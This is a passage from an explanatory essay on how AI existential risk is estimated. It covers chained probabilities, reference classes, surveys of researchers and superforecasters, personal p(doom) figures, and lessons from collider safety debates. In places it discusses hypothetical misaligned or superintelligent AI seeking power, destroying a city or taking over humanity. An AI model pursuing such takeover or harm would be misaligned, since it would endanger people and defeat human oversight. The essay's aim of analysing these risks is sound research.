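Treating the stories as independent makes the risk look five times smaller than it is. Adelstein's chain could contain the same error. If ordinary training failed, that would be evidence that alignment is hard, and a forecaster who forgot this would overrate better alignment methods. Adelstein gives those methods a 70% chance after ordinary training has failed, the same chance he gave ordinary training. He says his figures are conditional, so he may already have lowered this one to account for the failure.

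One safeguard can also make another less likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have stopped in time. A failure of oversight could therefore make a ban more likely, in which case multiplying the probabilities that each safeguard fails, as if they were independent, would overstate the risk.

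### Missing routes

Even correct conditional probabilities cover only the routes a forecaster has thought of. Leonard Dung, a philosopher in Bochum, points out that a chain of steps toward disaster therefore tends to underestimate the risk, because it leaves out other disasters, while a list of survival stories tends to overestimate it, because it leaves out other ways to survive. He proposes using the first estimate as a lower bound and the second as an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of them must be wrong.

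Adelstein's chain lists ways to survive, so his 2.6% should be an upper bound. Carlsmith's chain should give a lower bound, but his estimate was 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later, both above Adelstein's upper bound. Carlsmith's estimate also stops at 2070, while Adelstein's has no deadline, which should make Adelstein's higher. By Dung's test, the two can't both be right. The bounds are only as reliable as the individual probabilities, and Adelstein and Carlsmith disagree about those by more than the gap the bounds were supposed to measure.

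Dung's example of a neglected survival story is a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Similarly, humanity may have avoided destroying itself because no single person has the power to do it. Cappelen and colleagues replied that they would happily add this as a fifth story, and accepted that their method gives only an upper bound. They doubt that the bound is far too high, though, because if someone lists the obvious reasons why a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, the friend will seldom stay away for any other reason. This seems less convincing for AI, because we have no experience of civilizations surviving superintelligence to draw on, as we do of friends missing parties.

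They also question whether many AIs would be safer than one. If the AIs bargained, the aligned ones might secure a share of the world's resources for people. But the AIs might fight instead, the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill people anyway, and aligned AIs might be weaker if making them safe had reduced their abilities.

Routes to disaster that the multiplication leaves out may matter just as much. Adding Adelstein's 8% for other dangers to his 2.6% gives a total of about 10%, if the two hardly overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki, who give no probability of extinction, object to using one universal multiplication for everything, because misalignment, deliberate misuse and careless deployment work differently and need different safeguards. Blocking one route doesn't make the world safe if another remains open. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop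 on the subject, notes that experts contest both the structure of the scenarios and the values that go into them. It adds that existing analyses usually deal with this by describing several scenarios rather than by modeling the uncertainty.

### Learning from similar cases

A forecaster can also start from past cases instead of a chain of conditional probabilities. Insurers do this when they set a new driver's premium based on the accidents of other drivers of the same age. The set of comparable cases is called a reference class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for AI that surpasses people, and the resulting estimates differed widely.

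One class covers species that met a newly dominant species, such as large animals in places where humans arrived. The share that died out ranges from 0 to 67%, depending on the comparison, with a weighted average of about 7%. Another class covers known threats to human survival, such as asteroids, supernovas and biological weapons, and none of his estimates for these is above 0.06%.

A third class is inventions that once looked dangerous. None of them has caused human extinction, but a run of good luck doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff therefore used a standard statistical formula that starts from an open-minded assumption about the risk and lowers it with every harmless case. After n dangerous inventions and no extinctions, it gives:

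P(extinction from the next one) = 0.5 / (n + 1)

The result is about 6% with 7 dangerous inventions and about 0.6% with 81, close to the two ends of his range. So the answer depends largely on which inventions count as dangerous, which he had to decide for himself. It also depends on the starting assumption. Treating every level of risk as equally likely changes the formula to 1 / (n + 2), which nearly doubles both results.

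Across all the classes and ways of combining them, his probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. He also estimated that such AI would control between 5% and 60% of humanity's present resources. He suggests the risk of existential catastrophe lies between the two ranges. This isn't a strict limit, because an AI could control a lot of resources on people's behalf.

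Critics call the method "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep choosing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the figures are a starting point to adjust in light of other arguments. For example, suppose someone starts at 4% and then finds evidence three times as likely if humanity is heading for extinction as if it isn't. The odds rise from 4:96 to 12:96, which is a probability of about 11%.

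The size of the adjustment still depends on how AI differs from the past cases. The asteroid figures are probably too low a starting point, because an asteroid, unlike a superintelligent AI, can't act to stop people from deflecting it. The figures for species may be too high, because people can train and test AI systems, whereas mammoths couldn't do this to the humans who hunted them.

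## What experts and forecasters estimate

Most people who give a probability for AI risk don't show how they got it. A few multiply the probabilities of several premises or start from past cases, but respondents to the large surveys just give a figure. The answers depend heavily on who is asked and on the exact question.

### Thousands of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group contacted everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who replied.

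Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction. The general one asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very large figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

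Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean to 14.4%. The third question asked about the same catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. Taken together, these answers are inconsistent, because catastrophes caused by uncontrollable AI are a subset of those caused by AI and can't be more likely. Different people answered each question, but AI Impacts assigned them at random and the groups were large, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

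Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among good and bad outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. The assumption of more capable AI ought to raise the estimate, so the question's format probably lowered it. If wording alone can double the mean, the difference between 5% and 10% in this survey is not very informative.

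Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried had ignored the invitation. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good reply to the suspicion that activists inflated the result, but it doesn't show what the other 85% think.

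Self-selection can have a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees of an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a nearly identical question before the event began.

The 2023 answers predate most of the progress in AI agents. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon".

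### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" worked in teams and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. According to a summary by Hadshar and the institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070.

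Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed the forecasts of either the experts or the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a major danger. The organizers' reading material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may have made some participants reluctant to give a very different number.

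The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of some short-term questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

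This weakens any low estimate of the risk that depended on slow progress. According to one participant, many superforecasters' estimates did. But a low estimate can also come from confidence that people would stop a dangerous AI, which a mathematics contest doesn't test. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks.

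The Forecasting Research Institute now polls experts, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters on the panel no longer expect slower AI progress than the experts do. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

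The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's main figures on catastrophe, which date from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period, under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

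| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median estimate doubles between 2050 and 2100, so these experts don't expect the danger to end soon after AI catches up with people. They put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100 at 15%. They also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Quoting that figure as the risk of "AI catastrophe" would greatly overstate their pessimism about humanity's survival.

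People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 of them answered a survey before a private conference on the subject. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but thought disempowerment considerably more likely.

| Group | Outcome and deadline | Assumption | Median |
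|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome, no deadline | AI beats people at every task | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | None | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed by 2100 | Rapid progress | 10% |
| Existential-risk specialists, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | None | 25% |

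None of these groups estimated the probability of extinction if someone builds a superintelligence. The expert panel's estimate for its rapid scenario comes closest, but that scenario assumes AI at the level of the best humans, and the estimate excludes futures in which people lose control but survive.

### Individual estimates

People in the field often call their personal estimate their "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists many of these and notes that "doom" may mean extinction, disempowerment or existential catastrophe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's. Adelstein collected several more in his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

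| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Source | Conditional on building it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% | "Doom" | *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 | Not stated |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | "Doom" | *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 | Not stated here; yes in his book |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | About 33% | "Doom" | Adelstein, 2025 | Not stated |
| Carl Shulman, researcher | 20% | "Doom" | Adelstein, 2025 | Not stated |
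| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Public statement, 2023 | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Disaster on the scale of civilization | Podcast, 2023 | No |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | *The Precipice*, 2020 | No |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 1–40% | Existential catastrophe from AI takeover | Quoted by Adelstein, 2025 | Not stated |
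| Yann LeCun, computer scientist | Under 0.01% | "Doom" | *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 | Not stated |

Ord's 10% doesn't assume that people will build such an AI. If he thought they had a 50% chance of doing so within the century, his estimate would imply a 20% risk if they did. Amodei's figure includes harm done by people, organizations and states, so it isn't an estimate of misalignment alone. MacAskill's range is so wide that it rules out little more than near-certainty in either direction.

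Even one person's estimate can vary between lists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists it as 50%. Hinton explained in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% to account for the views of people he knew who were less worried.

Such lists probably also contain too few skeptics, because someone who finds the whole idea silly has little reason to work out a probability.

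### What expertise is worth here

Weather forecasters improve partly because they find out every day whether they were right, but nobody gets such feedback about human extinction. Answers to questions like this can also vary enormously with how the question is asked. When the organizers of the 2022 tournament asked members of the public for a percentage, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5%. When they first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

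AI Impacts doubts that the researchers it surveyed made a similar mistake. Someone who meant a tiny probability but felt they had to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave figures well above 5%. The respondents do seem to have meant the figures they gave, though their guesses may still be inaccurate.

People who know how to build AI also may not know the arguments about risk. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes this to suggest that better explanations might change minds, but it may also be that people who find the subject implausible stop reading about it. The most concerned experts knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only about 10% of those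 Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

Skeptics also point out that people have predicted the end of the world for centuries and have always been wrong. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to record a correct prediction. Forecasts of huge disasters that would have left survivors are a better test. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and this didn't happen. Failures like his are a good reason not to trust a frightening argument just because it is hard to refute. However, those who predicted that AI would soon become very powerful have done rather well so far, unlike those who doubted them.

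The people making these estimates also have interests at stake. An executive who says that AI might end civilization is also telling investors how powerful the product is, though such talk invites regulation too. LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta, which had a lot to lose from strict limits on AI. Safety researchers depend on donors who think the danger is serious, and Yudkowsky and Soares have staked their careers on it. AI Impacts says it had no need to please its funders because money for this kind of work was easy to find. That may be true, but the money is easy to find partly because some donors already worry about AI. Since people on every side have interests, those interests are a reason to check their arguments but don't help much in deciding whose estimate is right.

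### Averaging a disagreement

What should an outsider do when informed people disagree this much? A follow-up project by the Forecasting Research Institute provides two figures for the same outcome and date. It brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group, all of them experts, put AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. An outsider who thinks each group equally likely to have the right view of the problem should average them:

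0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12% ≈ 10%

If the outsider is 90% confident in the skeptics, the result is still about 2%:

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% ≈ 2.1%

The higher estimate dominates because the skeptics' figure can't go below zero. Replacing 0.12% with one in a million would hardly change either result. For a result below 1%, the outsider would have to be about 96% sure the skeptics were right.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a much lower answer. The two estimates are odds of about 1 to 4 and 1 to 832, and the square root of their product is about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. This method makes sense if both groups are making noisy estimates from the same evidence. The ordinary average makes more sense if one group has basically understood the situation and the other hasn't. The dispute about AI looks more like the second case, since people disagree about whether a superintelligence would seek power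 at all and whether anyone could stop it.

Adelstein considered raising his 2.6% estimate toward the higher figures of people he respects, such as Shulman. He decided against a large change because he thought they held unusual views on several separate steps of the argument. That is reasonable for someone who has examined the steps, but an outsider who hasn't has less reason to side with Adelstein over Shulman.

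Agreement among many people counts for less if they got their numbers from one another. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported the answers of 241 AI models to AI Impacts' general question. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. But the models probably learned the number from published surveys and other human writing, so they shouldn't count as 241 more experts.

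## The comparison with particle colliders

Physicists have also had to ask whether something they were building might destroy the world. In the 1940s, some worried that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In 1999 and 2008, members of the public worried that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Unlike the researchers who answer surveys about AI, the physicists could check these fears against well-tested laws and billions of years of evidence, but they still disagreed about what the resulting numbers meant.

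### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

A particle collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together, concentrating a lot of energy in a very small space. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, collides the nuclei of gold atoms. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, mostly collides protons, at much higher energies.

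The RHIC scare began with a letter in the July 1999 issue of *Scientific American*, which asked whether the machine might create small black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it couldn't, but brought up another hypothetical danger, the strangelet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that his attempt to reassure people seems to have started a new fear. The London *Sunday Times* then ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Brookhaven's director replied the next day that there was "no chance" of a disaster, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*. He also had four physicists write a report, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) lists Wilczek as one of them.

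*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, gave the most attention to strangelets. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Theorists have speculated that matter that also contains strange quarks might be more stable, and a strangelet is a small lump of this matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz calculated in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999) that the Earth would shrink to a ball about 100 meters in radius. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would surround itself with electrons, as an ordinary nucleus does.

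For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to grow, their most stable charge would have to be negative, and a collision would have to produce one. Jaffe and colleagues thought all four unlikely, especially the last, because the collisions are so hot that making a strangelet in one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Their deliberately high estimate of the chance that RHIC would ever produce a typical negative strangelet was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

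The second fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill. If so, a violent enough collision might knock a tiny region of space into a lower state. That region would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Black holes were a minor worry at RHIC, where gravity is too weak to form one by a factor of about 10²², but they became the main worry at the LHC. In some theories space has extra dimensions and gravity is much stronger at very short distances, so the LHC might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation. Nobody has direct evidence of this radiation, but the particle theorist Michael Peskin considers the theoretical case for it very strong (Peskin, *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*). If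 the black holes did not evaporate, one might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

### The cosmic-ray argument

The best-known reply is that nature has already done these experiments. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some of them hit the Earth with far more energy than any collider can supply. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, made the argument for the LHC in roughly these steps:

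1. Each LHC beam carries protons with an energy of 7 trillion electronvolts. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so most of its energy goes into driving the debris forward. It needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to produce an equally violent collision.
2. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least that energy hit each square centimeter of the Earth per second. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimeters and has existed for about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.5 × 10²² collisions.
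3. Each of the LHC's two main detectors should see about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime. The Earth has therefore been through the equivalent of roughly 100,000 LHC programs.
4. The Earth is still here, so the LHC's collisions are very unlikely to destroy it.

Including every star in the visible universe raises the count to about 10³¹ LHC programs.

Jaffe and colleagues used the same method for vacuum decay. A bubble of altered space that started long ago, even in a distant galaxy, would have reached the Earth by now. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy have happened close enough for a bubble to have reached us. RHIC planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, and dividing this by 10⁴⁷ gives a limit on the risk of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold nuclei are much rarer in cosmic rays, so the limit for collisions between them is weaker, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

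In 2005 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Vacuum decay leaves nobody behind to observe it, so even if it were common, any surviving observers would find that it had never reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to close the gap using the date the Earth formed, and concluded that accelerators carried a risk below 10⁻¹² a year. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent described a fundamental error in this argument too in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. In a later version of their paper, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him and others for spotting loopholes. The gap is less of a problem for evidence from distant stars, because people on Earth could survive the destruction of those stars and notice that they were missing.

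### Where the argument is weaker

An important difference between the natural and artificial collisions is how slowly their products can move. Cosmic rays hit targets at rest, so whatever they create flies off at close to the speed of light. A collider's beams meet head-on and can create something that is hardly moving. Similarly, when a truck hits a parked car, the wreckage slides forward, but when two equal trucks meet head-on, it stays roughly where it is.

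This matters for strangelets because a fast one would probably break apart when it hit other nuclei, while a slow one might survive and start to grow. The Moon's survival is therefore weaker evidence that colliders are safe. Dar and colleagues instead considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would gather in the gas that forms new stars, and a star that contained one would eventually blow up like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovas per galaxy every thousand years. From this, Dar and colleagues derived an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk from running RHIC for ten years.

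This argument also has a loophole. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay long before a star can form. At RHIC it would have time to come to rest and begin growing, but in space it would leave no trace. Jaffe and colleagues thought this contrived. They also warned that no limit is possible if one allows "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, listed flaws in the limits but agreed that these did not weaken the theoretical arguments against strangelets.

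Black holes raised the same difficulty at the LHC. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth whatever its speed, so the ordinary cosmic-ray argument covers it. But a neutral one would be what Peskin calls "slippery". One made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the planet, while one made at the LHC might stay. As Peskin explains, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this case in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a slippery black hole. Under some theories, a black hole would take 100 billion years to consume the Earth, much longer than the Earth will last. Under others, it would take only thousands of years, but it would then consume a white dwarf about ten thousand times faster, and many white dwarfs and neutron stars are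 more than a billion years old.

The reassurance doesn't automatically extend to more powerful machines. Very energetic cosmic rays are rare, and Peskin notes that there is little experience of collisions above 100 trillion electronvolts. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, had to redo the analysis for a proposed collider at that energy.

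### Tiny limits and expected deaths

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accepted most of the physics but objected to the physicists' claim that their limits were reassuring. He multiplied each limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The table shows the results for the limits on the risk of a strangelet disaster during RHIC's planned ten years. The first four limits are based on the Moon's survival and differ in which natural collisions count as similar enough to RHIC's.

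| Evidence and assumption | Upper limit on the risk | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron, at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 (no limit) | 6 billion |
| Supernovas: the main limit of Dar and colleagues | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |

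The 10⁻⁵ limit comes from the Moon's survival. If each collision has a chance q of making a dangerous strangelet, Jaffe and colleagues expected about 2 × 10¹⁶ × q strangelets to have started growing on the Moon, after allowing for those that break up. If that number is 1, then q is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the total risk from RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions is 10⁻⁵. Kent pointed out that when the expected number is 1, the Moon still has a 37% chance of having escaped, so its survival isn't strong evidence against a risk that high. For the Moon's survival to be less than 5% likely, the expected number would have to be 3, which would raise the limit to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

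The first version of the RHIC review had even weaker limits. The reviewers described one of them, about 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this description after Kent criticized it, and in the revised version they make no judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Kent believed that the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the original wording. Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which over 500 million years would allow a chance of about 63% that RHIC destroys the Earth.

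These limits are upper bounds, so they are all compatible with a true risk of zero, which is what Kent thought current theory implied. But he argued that if a limit is supposed to be reassuring on its own, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. He was confident that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the 2 × 10⁻⁸ limit, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent's multiplication is the expected-value method, though, and most people who reject that method do so because they want to be more careful about huge losses.

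For comparison, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which cap the risk of killing a handful of people at one in a million a year. Applied consistently, these rules would limit the risk of killing everyone to about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN had considered a much looser standard, under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent didn't find this convincing, because the owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't defend it by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

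Kent conceded that an experiment's benefits might justify a risk that wasn't negligible. But its supporters would then have to argue that the benefits were worth the risk, and they had instead told the public that the risk was negligible. His criticism doesn't show that RHIC was dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory, which Kent deliberately left aside, and the theory was much more reassuring than the limits.

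### Compton's three in a million

Kent also looked for an earlier case of a scientist deciding how much risk of global catastrophe to accept, and found one in the making of the atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what such a bomb would do to the air around it. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so the bomb might heat the nearby air until its nitrogen fused, which would heat the next layer, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to go to his superior, Arthur Compton.

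Hans Bethe recalled working on the problem and finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" in an interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Like any fire, the reaction could spread only if it produced heat faster than it lost heat. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report by three of the bomb project's scientists, who concluded that the hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions supplied. Kent notes that they admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended more research. They gave no figure for the risk.

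The novelist Pearl Buck published a figure for the risk in 1959, in a magazine article about a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Nobody has found such a calculation. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". When Kent asked him about the figure through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large. Kent suspects that Compton did say it, because he never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with human survival.

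The number also changed in later retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of what Buck wrote. Bethe's wording varied too. Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely", which is weaker than impossible. If Compton did mean three in a million, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, not counting those the bomb was meant to kill.

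### When the safety argument may be wrong

A safety report may put the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but this is only the risk if the report's reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the probability of disaster is the sum of two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster and argument sound) + P(disaster and argument flawed)

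By the definition of conditional probability, each part is a product:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that the report's figure is 10⁻⁹, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if there were one:

P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The answer is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second part. If the scientists refined their calculation and got 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹, the total would barely change. Only checking the argument or finding an independent one would lower the total much.

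A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that if all biomedical journals got as much scrutiny as the best ones, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their papers. The supernova argument for RHIC has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%. Physicists have also made mistakes when lives were at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

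Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, the second part of the sum had to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to be that confident and called for more analysis before the LHC went ahead.

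Their conclusion depends on how likely a disaster is if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. An experiment can be safe even if an argument for its safety is wrong. In 1999, Wilczek gave reasons for thinking that colliders couldn't make black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* says that advances in string theory later undermined those reasons, but physicists had others for thinking that black holes would be harmless. By 2008, the case for the LHC's safety had three layers. Black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars limited the damage they could do. Ord and colleagues praised this approach because a disaster would require all three layers to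 fail. The first two are also unlikely to fail together. Peskin explains that a black hole would lose its charge through a process closely related to Hawking radiation, so if it couldn't evaporate, it probably couldn't become neutral either.

One objection to the formula is that uncertainty might just as well lower the risk. This is generally true, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion. Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method. If it had a 90% chance of being wrong, the risk in the example would still be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

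RHIC and the LHC have since run for years without causing a catastrophe. This does little to settle the dispute, because a machine with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe would almost certainly have run safely too.

### How far AI resembles a collider

These cases offer some support to skeptics about AI risk. Teller's idea had a clear physical mechanism and worried some of the best physicists of the time, but a calculation ruled it out. So a detailed account of a catastrophe isn't enough to show that the danger is real, even when famous scientists take it seriously. If nobody has yet tried to rule out a danger, the claim that nobody can is a weak reason for alarm. The strangelet scenario also required several unlikely things to be true at once, and critics say the same about AI takeover scenarios.

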